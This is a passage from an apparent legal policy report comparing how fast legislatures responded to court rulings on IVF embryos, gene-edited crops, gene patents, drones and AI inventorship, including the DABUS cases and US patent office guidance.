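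The Alabama Code's *Civil and criminal immunity regarding in vitro fertilization; individuals or entities* (2024) bars lawsuits and prosecutions over damage to an embryo against anyone providing or receiving IVF services, even if a clinic was careless. It took away the wrongful death claim that the court had just given patients who lose embryos through a provider's negligence, and probably their older negligence claims too. Manufacturers of IVF equipment got less protection. They cannot be prosecuted but can still owe damages, which the law limits by a formula.

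The immunity applied to past events but not to cases already in court on 6 March, so the three couples could continue their suits. All three had dropped them by the end of 2024. Meanwhile, the hospital in Mobile announced that it would stop offering IVF at the end of the year because it was worried about litigation.

The legislature left in place the ruling's central point, that a frozen embryo is a "child" under the 1872 statute, but IVF providers no longer have to pay damages for its death. This would still be an override by Christiansen and Eskridge's definition, because the law changed the outcome of later cases. Legislators may have avoided the question of whether embryos are children because a statute denying it could have invited a challenge under the state constitution. The uncertainty has spread beyond Alabama. Weinstock (2026), in *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood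 Laws' Unknowns*, found patients and clinics in several states still confused about what fetal personhood laws mean for them.

### Gene-edited plants in Europe

Since 2001, EU law has required developers of a genetically modified organism (GMO) to label it and to get a safety assessment and official approval before selling it. Legislators exempted an older method, mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and select the useful mutants. They wrote the law a decade before the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species.

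The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several environmental groups argued that plants made with the newer methods should not qualify for the exemption. In January 2018 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice recommended a broader reading, but on 25 July the judges held that the exemption covers only methods with a history of conventional use and a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change to its DNA therefore needed full GMO approval, although a plant with many random changes caused by radiation did not.

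In November 2019, national governments asked the European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, for a study. The Commission published it in April 2021, concluding that the 2001 rules did not suit some of the new techniques, and then held a public consultation. It proposed a regulation on 5 July 2023, 1,806 days after the ruling. Negotiating and adopting the regulation took another 1,078 days. Most of the delay came before there was a bill, as with the Computer Misuse Act and the NET Act.

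A dispute over patents took up much of the second period. Breeders can usually cross a conventional variety freely, but a company can patent a gene-edited trait. Small breeders and farmers feared that a few large seed companies would control the traits everyone needed, and that a farmer could infringe a patent without knowing it. In February 2024 the European Parliament backed the proposal by 307 votes to 263 but demanded a ban on patents for all plants made with the new techniques. Such a ban was hard to enact because European patents rest on a separate treaty whose members include countries outside the EU. Governments were also divided and did not agree on a position until March 2025.

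The two sides reached a deal in December 2025 that requires disclosure instead of a ban. Developers must enter their patents in a public database and may say whether they are willing to license them, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026). The Commission will also set up an expert group to study how patents affect breeding. Some members of Parliament still objected that the law did not settle whether genetic traits should be patentable.

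The regulation divides the plants into two categories. Those that conventional breeding could have produced are exempt from the GMO rules, though their seeds must be labelled. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GMO rules, as do plants edited to tolerate herbicides. National governments can refuse to allow cultivation of plants in this second category, and organic farmers may not use either category for now. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the regulation the most radical change to EU rules on GMOs in three decades.

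The Parliament approved the governments' text without amendment on 17 June 2026. Under the EU treaties, that approval completed adoption, 2,884 days after the ruling (Council of the European Union, *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026). The rules apply only two years after publication, from about the middle of 2028, so breeders will have waited almost ten years from the ruling for any practical change.

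England closed the same gap sooner. EU law stopped binding Britain at the end of 2020, and the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act received Royal Assent 812 days later, on 23 March 2023. The British government could write its own bill and had a majority to pass it. But breeders in England waited until November 2025 for the regulations that let them use the new system for plants.

The EU institutions were also under little pressure to act. Unlike the Alabama ruling, the EU ruling took no existing treatment or product away from the public. It mainly hurt breeders, who did not develop crops they otherwise would have. Environmental groups and organic farmers were content with the law as the Court had left it.

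### Patents on human genes

In the 1990s Myriad Genetics, a Utah company, located BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It patented the genes' DNA as isolated from the rest of the chromosome, and used the patents to stop other American laboratories from selling tests. Patients, doctors and researchers sued. On 13 June 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously held that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented merely because someone has isolated it. The Court allowed patents on complementary DNA, a laboratory-made copy that leaves out the stretches that do not code for proteins. Rival laboratories announced cheaper tests the same day.

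The ruling was one of three in which the Court restricted patents. In 2012 it had restricted patents on medical tests that rely on natural relationships, such as the link between the level of a drug in the blood and its correct dose. In 2014 it restricted patents on abstract ideas carried out by computer. Drug and diagnostic companies and some software companies have asked Congress to reverse all three rulings.

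Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons published a draft bill in 2019 that would have abolished the court-made exceptions. They heard from 45 witnesses over three days that June, but patients' groups and civil liberties organisations objected that the bill would bring back gene patents, and the senators did not introduce it. Tillis introduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act in 2022, and he and Coons introduced further versions in 2023 and 2025. These would bar patents on human genes as they exist in the body but allow patents on isolated genes, which would reverse the main holding of *Myriad*.

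At a Senate hearing in July 2026, several senators strongly supported the bill, while others seemed worried about its effect on health care costs, according to Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs*. By early December Congress had not passed it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Tillis, who did not run for re-election, leaves the Senate at the same time.

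Opinions differ on whether *Myriad* exposed a gap at all. Supporters of the bill point out that the US Patent Office had granted patents on isolated genes for about 30 years, and that companies invested on that basis. Congress had never voted to exclude genes. The EU expressly allowed patents on isolated genes in 1998. Some judges share the concern about diagnostic tests. In 2019 the appeals court that hears patent cases voted seven to five not to reconsider its rejection of a patent on a test for a neurological disease. Several of the judges wrote that they thought such tests deserved patents but that the Supreme Court's decisions left them no choice, and they asked the Court or Congress to act.

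Opponents reply that the Court applied an old rule against patenting products of nature and reached a sensible result. The US Justice Department had argued in 2010 that isolated genes should not be patentable. Patients gained cheaper tests and the chance of a second opinion. On this view, Congress has nothing to repair, and the lobbying is an ordinary attempt by companies to get a more favorable law.

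*Myriad* fits the definition of a gap, because Congress never chose either to allow gene patents or to forbid them. But it is a weak example, because Congress has held hearings and left the law alone for 13 years, and it is unclear whether it is content with the law or a majority wants change and can't pass it. Leaving *Myriad* out would cut the median for this field from 1,702 days to about 860, halfway between 19 and 1,702.

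### Genetic discrimination, where no ruling forced the issue

Congress also took 13 years to pass a law against genetic discrimination, without any court defeat to prompt it. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first bill in 1995, when tests for disease genes were just reaching patients. People feared that insurers would refuse to cover those with a bad result, or that employers would fire them. Researchers reported that some patients were declining useful tests for that reason.

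The courts gave the campaign little help, because existing law already partly covered the best-known abuses. In 1998 a federal appeals court let workers at a government laboratory in California sue over secret tests for the sickle cell trait. In 2001 the federal agency that enforces employment law used the existing disability statute to sue a railway company for secretly testing workers with wrist injuries for a genetic marker, and the company stopped. Business groups could therefore argue that a new law was unnecessary and would only produce lawsuits.

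The Senate passed a genetic nondiscrimination bill by 95 votes to 0 in 2003 and another by 98 to 0 in 2005, but Republican leaders in the House never held a vote on either. After Democrats won control of the House, it passed a bill by 420 votes to 3 in April 2007. One senator, Tom Coburn, then held the bill up for most of a year. President Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act on 21 May 2008. The law was delayed despite near-unanimous support because a few people controlled the timetable and risked little by holding it up.

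The Act's broad definition of a genetic test has covered at least one use that lawmakers did not foresee. A warehouse company in Georgia took cheek swabs from two workers to find out who had been leaving faeces on its floors. It argued that the Act covered only tests that reveal something about a person's health, but the judge disagreed, and in 2015 a jury awarded the men $2.2 million. The Act does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. In 2020 Florida banned those insurers from using genetic test results, but Congress has not done so.

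## How fast did lawmakers respond to rulings on drones?

Congress took 207 days to restore a drone registration rule that a court had struck down. By comparison, it took 13 years to pass a law on genetic discrimination, which no court ruling had required. Two other American rulings on drones from the same period led to no statute. An appeal removed the problem in one of those cases, and the question in the other is still open.

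| Ruling | Date | What followed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Huerta v. Pirker*, first decision | 6 March 2014 | Reversal by the safety board, 17 November 2014 | 256 |
| *Boggs v. Merideth* | 21 March 2017 | No federal statute | Over 3,500 |
| *Taylor v. Huerta* | 19 May 2017 | Defence act, 12 December 2017 | 207 |

Only *Taylor* shows how long lawmakers took to close a gap. The ruling in *Pirker* was reversed, so it left no gap to count. The same would have been true of the ruling on cloned embryos if ministers had waited for their appeal. The judge in *Boggs* dismissed the case without deciding what the law was, and the question it raised has gone unanswered for more than nine years. Leaving *Boggs* out therefore makes lawmakers look faster than they were.

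### A paid flight over a university

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker was paid to film the University of Virginia's campus and medical centre from a small remote-controlled plane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, alleged that he had flown it through a tunnel with vehicles in it, under a crane, near an active heliport and straight at a person on the pavement. It ordered him to pay $10,000 for operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly.

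Pirker replied that a model plane was not an "aircraft" under the regulations. Since 1981 the FAA had offered model flyers only voluntary guidelines. On 6 March 2014 an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, agreed with him and held that no enforceable FAA rule governed the flight, according to Mondaq's *Administrator v. Pirker*. Geraghty thought that under the FAA's reading, the aviation regulations could apply even to someone flying a paper plane.

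The FAA appealed the next day, which suspended the decision. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals over FAA penalties, reversed the ruling that November in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). The board relied on the statutory definition of an aircraft, "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air". Congress's original 1958 wording had included contrivances "hereafter invented". The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether the flight had been reckless, and Pirker settled for $1,100.

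That left open how people could routinely fly drones commercially. In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, passed two years before the ruling, Congress had already told the agency to write a rule for small civil drones, so it had no reason to pass another statute. The act also let the agency approve safe operations in the meantime, which it did thousands of times. The FAA published the rule on 28 June 2016, 845 days after Geraghty's decision. People could now fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds for work if they held a remote pilot certificate, kept the drone in sight and stayed within limits on time and place.

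### Drone registration and the defence bill

Section 336 of the 2012 Act caused the next dispute. It barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" flown for recreation, provided the flyer met five conditions, such as following a nationwide club's safety guidelines and giving way to manned aircraft. Cheap camera drones soon brought in many hobbyists who had never joined a club, and safety incidents multiplied. In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register online, pay $5 and mark each drone with a number. Owners who did not register faced fines and up to three years in prison.

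On 19 May 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FAA's registration rule as it applied to model aircraft. John Taylor, a hobbyist living near Washington, had challenged the rule without a lawyer. The FAA argued that a much older statute already required owners to register their aircraft, and that the agency had merely stopped exempting models. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the FAA had never applied that statute to models, and that the rule imposed new duties, fees and penalties. He added that Congress was free to repeal the 2012 bar on FAA rules for model aircraft, but took no position on whether it should.

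This counts as a legal gap because a regulator had acted on a new technology and a court found that the regulator lacked the power to do so. It is an unusual one because Congress itself had created the bar only five years earlier. Congress was therefore being asked to correct its own recent wording, which is easier than deciding how an old statute should apply to something new.

The ruling had little practical effect. Owners still had to register commercial drones, and the FAA could still punish reckless flying. The agency also kept requiring registration from hobbyists who did not meet the five conditions, and in August 2017 the court refused to hold it in contempt for doing so. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), which upheld the commercial drone rule, the D.C. Circuit explained that the registration rule was faulty because it covered every model aircraft, including the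 protected ones. The FAA offered refunds, but by 3 November 2017 only 609 of 838,620 registered owners had asked for their $5 back, according to Insurance Journal (2017).

Hardly anyone organised against a fix. The drone industry's trade association had urged Congress to restore registration since the ruling, according to UAS Vision's *NDA Act Brings Back Drone Registration*. Even the Academy of Model Aeronautics, whose members the 2012 bar protected, supported registration in principle. It wanted the FAA to refine the thresholds, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Congress Poised to Reinstate Drone Registration*. Insurance Journal reported that the academy thought its members should not have to register with the FAA because they already registered with the academy.

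Congress was also due to renew the FAA's legislation that year, and National Law Review's *Model Aircraft Registration Rule Shot Down* described that bill as the opportunity for a fix. The FAA bill did not become law until October 2018. Congress put the fix in the National Defense Authorization Act instead, which sets military policy. Congress has passed that act every year since 1961, which makes it an unusually dependable way to enact other measures. The sponsors of the STOP CSAM Act are trying to use this year's version to pass their bill.

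The House's defence bill contained a clause encouraging the FAA and the military to cooperate on technology that helps drones avoid collisions, and the Senate's bill had nothing similar. When negotiators from the two chambers wrote the final text, they kept the clause and added a paragraph restoring the registration rule, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY18 NDAA Joint Explanatory Statement*. They justified the addition by citing the registration statute that the FAA had relied on unsuccessfully in court.

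Neither chamber had debated the paragraph on drone registration in its own bill. The negotiators released their agreement on 10 November 2017, and both chambers passed it the following week. To oppose drone registration, a member would have had to vote against a 740-page act that authorised the year's military spending. President Trump signed the act on 12 December.

The paragraph restored only one rule, which it identified by docket number and publication date. Hackaday's *The Zombie Rises Again* (2017) pointed out that it left the 2012 bar in place. Roberson's *New Drone Provisions Enacted Through National Defense Legislation* (2017) warned that the rule would lose the protection Congress had given it if the FAA changed it at all.

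Congress repealed the bar itself in the *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018*, 504 days after the ruling. Recreational flyers must now register, pass a safety test and keep their drones in sight. The repeal also allowed a 2021 rule that requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity. The time to fix is still 207 days, because the defence act named *Taylor* and reversed its result.

*Pirker* and *Taylor* differ mainly in what the FAA could do after each ruling. After *Pirker*, it could appeal, approve flights one by one and write a rule. The statute in *Taylor* barred it from writing the rule it wanted, so it could not close the gap for the hobbyists the statute protected. In *Bernstein*, the government changed its own export rules, and demand for a statute faded.

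### Who controls the air above a home?

In July 2015 William Merideth of Kentucky shot down David Boggs's drone with a shotgun, believing it was over his property. A state judge dismissed the criminal charges, saying Merideth had a right to shoot at it. "It is a huge gray area," Merideth said afterwards, according to Fortune (2016). Boggs sued in federal court for $1,500 in damages and asked the court to declare that he had been flying in federal airspace and that property owners cannot shoot at drones there.

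In 1946, in a case about military planes flying low over a chicken farm, the Supreme Court held that landowners own at least as much of the airspace above their land as they can use in connection with it. The Court did not set the height at which that ownership ends. This rarely mattered while planes generally stayed above 500 feet, but small drones fly below 400 feet.

Judge Thomas Russell dismissed *Boggs v. Merideth* on 21 March 2017 without deciding who controls the airspace above private land. Damage to property is a matter for state law, and the question of federal airspace would arise only if Merideth claimed he was protecting his land and Boggs replied that the drone had not been over it. Russell also noted that the FAA was not involved and that nobody knew of another pending suit on the question. Boggs could still have sued in a Kentucky court, but a state ruling would not have bound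 courts elsewhere.

Members of Congress have tried both to override state and local drone laws and to protect them. In April 2016 the Senate voted 95 to 3 for an aviation bill that would have overridden state and local laws on drone operation, and Senator Dianne Feinstein called that clause "unfinished business" that needed removing, according to the Congressional Record's *Section 2152 of the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Bill* (2016). The clause never became law. On 25 May 2017, six days after *Taylor*, Feinstein and three colleagues introduced the *Drone Federalism Act of 2017* (2017), which would have protected state and local powers over low-flying drones but never left committee. In 2019 and 2021 Senator Mike Lee, one of her cosponsors, proposed giving states and landowners more control over the lowest 200 feet of airspace, but neither proposal became law.

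Congress asked for a study. The House's 2018 aviation bill would have assigned it to the Transportation Department's inspector general, according to Rupprecht Law's *H.R. 4 FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018*, but the final Act gave it to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2020, the GAO set out the competing legal positions but did not resolve them. Congress renewed the FAA's powers again in 2024 without settling the matter.

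Some states have written their own rules. Since 2015, Nevada has let landowners sue anyone who flies a drone below 250 feet over their property after having flown there before and been warned. Oregon has a similar law. In 2015, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made it trespass to fly below 350 feet without permission, because he feared it would expose hobbyists and approved commercial users to lawsuits. Cities have less power to regulate drones. In September 2017, a federal judge struck down an ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, that banned drone flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's consent, because it conflicted with federal law. Under FAA guidance revised in 2023, states may enforce general laws on privacy and trespass but may not regulate flight safety.

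*Boggs* took no powers away from the FAA or any other agency. Landowners in some states gained a right to sue, and the loser was one hobbyist with a $1,500 claim, so no department had a reason to draft a clause for the next defence bill.

### The power to bring down dangerous drones

Police who stopped a dangerous drone risked breaking federal law, a problem that no court had exposed. Damaging or destroying an aircraft is a federal crime, and the government treats drones as aircraft. Intercepting a drone's control signal could break the wiretap law that Congress passed after *Katz*, and taking over its controls could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Agencies that feared breaking these laws were unlikely to act, so the question was unlikely to reach a judge.

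The triggering events were incidents. On 26 January 2015 an off-duty government employee lost control of a small drone, which crashed on the White House lawn. By early 2017 Islamic State was dropping grenades from drones in Iraq. Congress responded one group of agencies at a time:

- In December 2016 it let the Defense and Energy Departments act against drones over certain sensitive sites, such as those holding nuclear weapons.
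- In December 2017 it rewrote the Defense Department's power in the same act that restored registration. Officials could jam a drone, take control of it, confiscate it or destroy it with reasonable force, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2017).
- In October 2018, two months after drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, it gave similar powers to the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security.
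- In December 2025, six months before the football World Cup, it used another defence act to extend the powers to trained state and local police.

The Secret Service, which guards the White House and is part of Homeland Security, therefore got this express power 1,348 days after the crash on the lawn. The 2018 powers were temporary, and Congress kept renewing them for short periods. In December 2024, after weeks of reported drone sightings over New Jersey, Senate leaders tried to extend the powers to local police without a formal vote, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Congress let the powers lapse for about six weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025.

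An agency's lack of power is therefore not enough to make Congress act quickly. The 2017 defence act is a fair test because the same negotiators dealt with both problems in one bill. The act fully restored the FAA's registration rule. The administration had asked in May for every federal agency to have the power to bring down drones, but according to Roberson, Congress gave it only to the Defense Department.

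The two requests differed in what Congress had to decide. The registration rule had been in force for 17 months, more than 800,000 people had complied with it, and the negotiators could restore it in a paragraph. The power to bring down drones was new, and lawmakers had to decide who could intercept signals without a warrant and what would happen if jamming affected passenger planes. Civil liberties groups also opposed the 2018 measure. Congress probably moved quickly after *Taylor* because the agency could not act alone and the remedy was already written.

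## What have legislatures done since courts ruled that an AI cannot be an inventor?

No legislature has passed a statute in response. Courts in at least seven countries have ruled that a patent needs a human inventor, and several said that any change was up to lawmakers. Patent offices have dealt with part of the problem through guidance. The outcome so far is more like what followed *Bernstein*, when the government changed its own rules and Congress did nothing, than the quick repair of drone registration.

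### Thaler's test applications

Stephen Thaler, an American scientist, built an AI system that he called DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. From 2018 he applied in many countries for patents on two of its products. One was a light that flickers in a pattern meant to attract attention. The other was a food or drink container with pits and bulges in its wall, so that several containers can lock together and then come apart because the wall is flexible, according to Thyagarajan, in *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law?*

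Thaler named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents for himself as the machine's owner, since a machine cannot own anything (Yabe 2025, *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*). He said DABUS had come up with both inventions without human help, so naming a person as the inventor would be false. In the United States, that person would also have had to swear falsely that they believed they were the inventor.

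Stephen Thaler could have avoided the dispute by naming himself as the inventor, but he wanted a ruling. The law professor Ryan Abbott ran the patent applications as test cases through a group called the Artificial Inventor Project. Abbott argues that if nobody can patent what inventive machines produce, people will invest less in the machines and keep more of the results secret.

No court decided whether DABUS had invented anything. Patent offices objected to DABUS being named as the inventor, and judges in Britain and Japan assumed Thaler's account of the facts was correct.

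### The words each court relied on

| Court | Date | Words at issue | Days without a statute, to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Federal Court, Australia | 13 April 2022 | A patent goes to "a person who" is the inventor or takes title from the inventor | 1,697 |
| Federal Circuit, United States | 5 August 2022 | An inventor is an "individual" | 1,583 |
| Supreme Court, United Kingdom | 20 December 2023 | The inventor is the "actual deviser" | 1,081 |
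| Federal Court of Justice, Germany | 11 June 2024 | The applicant must name the "inventor" | 907 |
| Intellectual Property High Court, Japan | 30 January 2025 | "A person that invents an invention" may obtain a patent | 674 |

Thaler succeeded at first in two countries. South Africa granted him a patent in July 2021, but its patent office does not check whether an invention deserves one, and its law does not define "inventor". The same week, Justice Jonathan Beach of Australia's Federal Court ruled that DABUS could be an inventor. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun like "dishwasher", which can describe a thing as well as a person. Five judges of the same court reversed him in April 2022. They held that under the Patents Act, every right to a patent comes from an inventor who is a person, so nobody can be granted a patent on an application that names only a machine as the inventor.

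In the US case, *Thaler v. Vidal*, the Federal Circuit ruled that an AI cannot be an inventor because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the Supreme Court had said normally means a human being. Thaler argued that recognising AI inventors would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the Federal Circuit held that policy could not override clear text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026). The Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from the whole country, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2023, so Congress has had no reason to wait for another court to rule.

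In Britain, Thaler also argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. Lord Kitchin, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected this because that rule covers physical things and an invention is an idea. He added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

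Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but it accepted Thaler's fallback wording, which named him as the inventor and said he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The ruling therefore barely exposes a gap, because an applicant can disclose the AI's role and still get a patent.

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) considered the Patent Act as a whole. The Act requires an applicant's *shimei* or *meishō* (a person's name or a company's name), but only an inventor's *shimei*. Its rules on employees' inventions are likewise written for human inventors. Thaler replied that legislators could not have deliberately excluded AI inventions because they had never heard of them. The court answered that it could not create a right on the basis of that omission.

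Several courts left any change to the legislature. The Australian judges listed unresolved questions, such as whether the patent should go to the machine's owner, the software developer or the data supplier, and thought the matter fairly urgent. In Britain's Court of Appeal in 2021, Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing wrote that Parliament would have to amend the 1977 Act before anyone could patent a machine's invention. The Japanese court said the issue "requires a discussion for legislation" that weighs industrial policy and international cooperation. In the American case, the trial judge said that any expansion of patent law would be up to Congress, but the Federal Circuit did not invite Congress to act.

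Thaler also tried to register American copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with another of his systems as its author. On 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Act does not define "author", but it bases the length of copyright on the author's lifetime and provides for the author's heirs, which makes no sense for a machine. The court said that if the rule ever held back creative work, Congress could consider that argument. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, ending it. The gap was still open on 5 December 2026, 627 days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

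These six cases are closer to a single open case than to six independent observations, because one man brought them all and lawmakers can see what other countries have done. The oldest part, in Australia, has now been open for about 1,700 days, the median time Congress took when it overrode a Supreme Court decision.

### Reviews and proposals

Britain reviewed the question before its Supreme Court ruled. In October 2021 the government consulted on four options:

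- leave the law alone;
- widen "inventor" to include the humans responsible for an AI system;
- let applicants name an AI;
- create a new kind of protection for AI inventions.

In June 2022 the British government chose to leave patent law unchanged, because most respondents to its consultation thought AI could not yet invent without human help. It promised to keep the matter under review and to raise it internationally. Academics have continued to propose a separate right for AI inventions. Alexandra George and Toby Walsh, two Australian professors, argued for one in 2022 because a full patent might last too long for inventions that took so little human effort.

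In the United States, both houses' judiciary committees have held hearings on AI and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service told members in January 2026 that they could legislate on inventorship if they disliked the patent office's approach, or wait and see how it worked. The bills it listed concerned what can be patented, the subject of the dispute after *Myriad*, rather than who can be an inventor. On copyright, the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that existing law could handle AI-generated works. Australia has not amended its Patents Act, although its judges had asked for some urgency.

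Japan has gone furthest towards a statute. In its annual intellectual property programme of June 2025, the government left open whether an AI could be an inventor and asked the advisory panel on patent law to reach conclusions, according to Yabe. The panel then dropped the subject for a while, and AI does not appear in the Japan Patent Office's agenda for the panel's November 2025 meeting. On 4 March 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal, and SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, said it hoped legislation would settle the question. The panel put AI back on its agenda for 16 June, according to MLex's *Japan patent panel to revisit AI, cross-border invention rules*, but no bill has followed. Counting from the Supreme Court's dismissal would cut Japan's figure from 674 days to 276.

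India may produce the next ruling. Its patent office refused Thaler's container application on 15 April 2026, and on 30 July the Delhi High Court asked the office to respond to his appeal. Indian law uses the phrase "true and first inventor" and excludes people who merely import an invention. According to Thyagarajan, Thaler argues that the Act does not expressly require an inventor to be a natural person. But the patent office also found that the container lacked an inventive step and that Thaler had not proved his right to apply. The court could dismiss the appeal on either ground without deciding whether an AI can be an inventor.

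### How much must a human contribute?

*Thaler v. Vidal* did not address the more common situation in which a person invents something with an AI's help. The US Patent and Trademark Office did so in guidance issued in February 2024, 557 days after the ruling. Under American law, the inventor is whoever conceives the invention, which means forming a complete idea of it that a skilled person could carry out without excessive experiment.

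The 2024 guidance borrowed a test that courts use for human co-inventors. At least one person had to contribute significantly to each of a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers. An AI could contribute as much as a human co-inventor would. Designing a prompt to get a particular solution to a specific problem might meet the test, but giving the system a general goal did not.

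In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance. The replacement treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. When only one person is involved, it drops the co-inventor test, and the only question is whether that person conceived the invention. Some patent holders welcomed the simpler rule. The Congressional Research Service points out that it arguably gives less help when the AI supplies some or all of the core idea. The guidance does not explain who conceived the invention if the user did not and a tool cannot.

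The patent office's guidance is only a partial fix. It covers how examiners should treat inventions made with AI, but it cannot make an invention that no human conceived patentable. It does not bind courts, and no judge has yet approved it. The office replaced its first version in less than two years.

China's guidelines state that an inventor must be human, and South Korea appears to be planning guidance on who counts as an inventor, according to the Japan Patent Office's commissioned study on protecting AI inventions, *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2026).

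### Why has no legislature acted?

The simplest explanation is that applicants can name a human. Germany accepts Thaler himself as the inventor, and the European Patent Office does not check whether the named inventor is the right one. In Japan, Thaler argued that nobody would have standing to challenge a patent for falsely naming a human, because there would be no true inventor to complain. The court accepted that this could be a flaw in the existing law and left it to legislators.

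Naming a human is riskier in the United States, where a rival who is sued over a patent can attack it for having the wrong inventor. The law firm Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (商傳媒, 2026). The firm recommends that companies keep the prompts that show a person directing the work. Giving the AI genetic data on particular cancer patients and telling it to find genes that meet set conditions would help prove human conception, but asking it for any possible treatment would not, unless someone then did creative selection or testing. Companies can take these precautions themselves, so the precautions create little demand for a statute.

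A second possibility is that the rulings hurt no organised group. Thaler lost, but he was looking for a test case. Microsoft, Google, Novartis and Ericsson responded to a US consultation on AI inventorship, and Managing IP's *USPTO consultation shows tech titans remain sceptical of AI inventorship* reports that the big companies did not favour the idea. The Japanese study found opinion more divided among 11 companies and research institutes that use AI, with four wanting patents for inventions that an AI makes on its own and four opposing them. Drug makers feared that without patents they could not recover the high cost of testing a compound that an AI had found. Electronics and communications firms feared that rich foreign AI developers would accumulate patents. Eight of the 11 saw no need to change the test for who is an inventor.

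Eleven interviews are too few to prove much about Japanese industry, but they suggest that one industry could lose out and that another would oppose it. After *Taylor*, by contrast, even the model flyers' association supported drone registration in principle.

Governments may simply prefer the current rule. Britain chose to keep it after a consultation, and the US patent office has kept it under two presidents. This evidence is hard to interpret, because a government under no pressure also tends to leave the law alone. Japan does not fit this pattern well, since its government asked for a conclusion. Some of the Japanese experts interviewed for the study advised against writing a ban on AI inventions into the definition of "invention", so that Japan could respond flexibly if other countries began to protect them.

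International treaties give legislatures some reason for caution. Inventors usually want patents in many countries, and the Paris Convention lets them use the date of their first application when they file elsewhere within a year. The US patent office will not accept the earlier date if the foreign application names an AI as the sole inventor, so a country that recognised AI inventors would be offering patents that could cause their owners trouble abroad. A European country would also have to deal with the European Patent Convention, which governs most of the patents its companies seek. The same obstacle defeated the European Parliament's ban on patents for gene-edited plants. Many companies in the Japanese study wanted any guidance to match other countries' rules.

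Britain and Ukraine both belong to the main copyright treaty, but each has made its own rules for computer-generated works. In 1988 Britain gave the copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to the person who made the arrangements for it. Ukraine created a separate 25-year right for computer-generated works in a law that took effect in 2023. A parliament could probably do something similar for patents, at least within its own borders.

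Legislatures have done little mainly because applicants can easily name a human as the inventor, which probably also contributes to the other reasons for inaction. Companies that can already get their patents have no reason to lobby, and governments that hear no complaints have no reason to risk a dispute with trading partners. Naming a human also hides the scale of the problem, since nobody knows how many granted patents name a person who did little more than run the AI.

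### Does it matter that AI now needs less help?

In 2022 British respondents could reasonably say that AI did not invent without people. AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures with little human help. Those proofs do not directly test the inventorship rule, because mathematical formulas are abstract ideas that nobody can patent in the United States. The pressure on patent law comes from applied work. *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI agents are now generating patentable output in drug discovery, chip design and materials research. The intellectual property secretariat of Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府知的財産戦略推進事務局) also notes concern that agents have made the unresolved questions more serious.

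The less a person contributes to an invention, the harder it is to truthfully name a human inventor. A chemist who asks an AI agent for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and receives a finished design, has stated a goal but has not conceived the molecule. A court that applied the 2025 guidance strictly would find no inventor and cancel the patent. The losing patent owner would have money and a sympathetic case, unlike Thaler. But its competitors would probably defend the ruling, since they could now sell the drug. Drug companies would also keep some protection even without a patent, because US law bars generic makers from relying on the original company's trial data for several years.

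The Japanese companies also worried that an AI could quickly publish huge numbers of technical ideas, because anything already published can block a later patent. Most of them thought examiners could cope by ignoring ideas that nobody could carry out.

It may be a long time before a court rules against a valuable patent. Patent offices do not require applicants to disclose that they used AI, and most of the companies interviewed in Japan opposed requiring this disclosure. An AI's role would usually come out only in litigation, when a rival demanded the laboratory's records. In the drug industry, such litigation often happens a decade or more after the application, so courts may not examine the molecules that AI agents are designing in 2026 until well into the 2030s.

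## What predicted a faster response?

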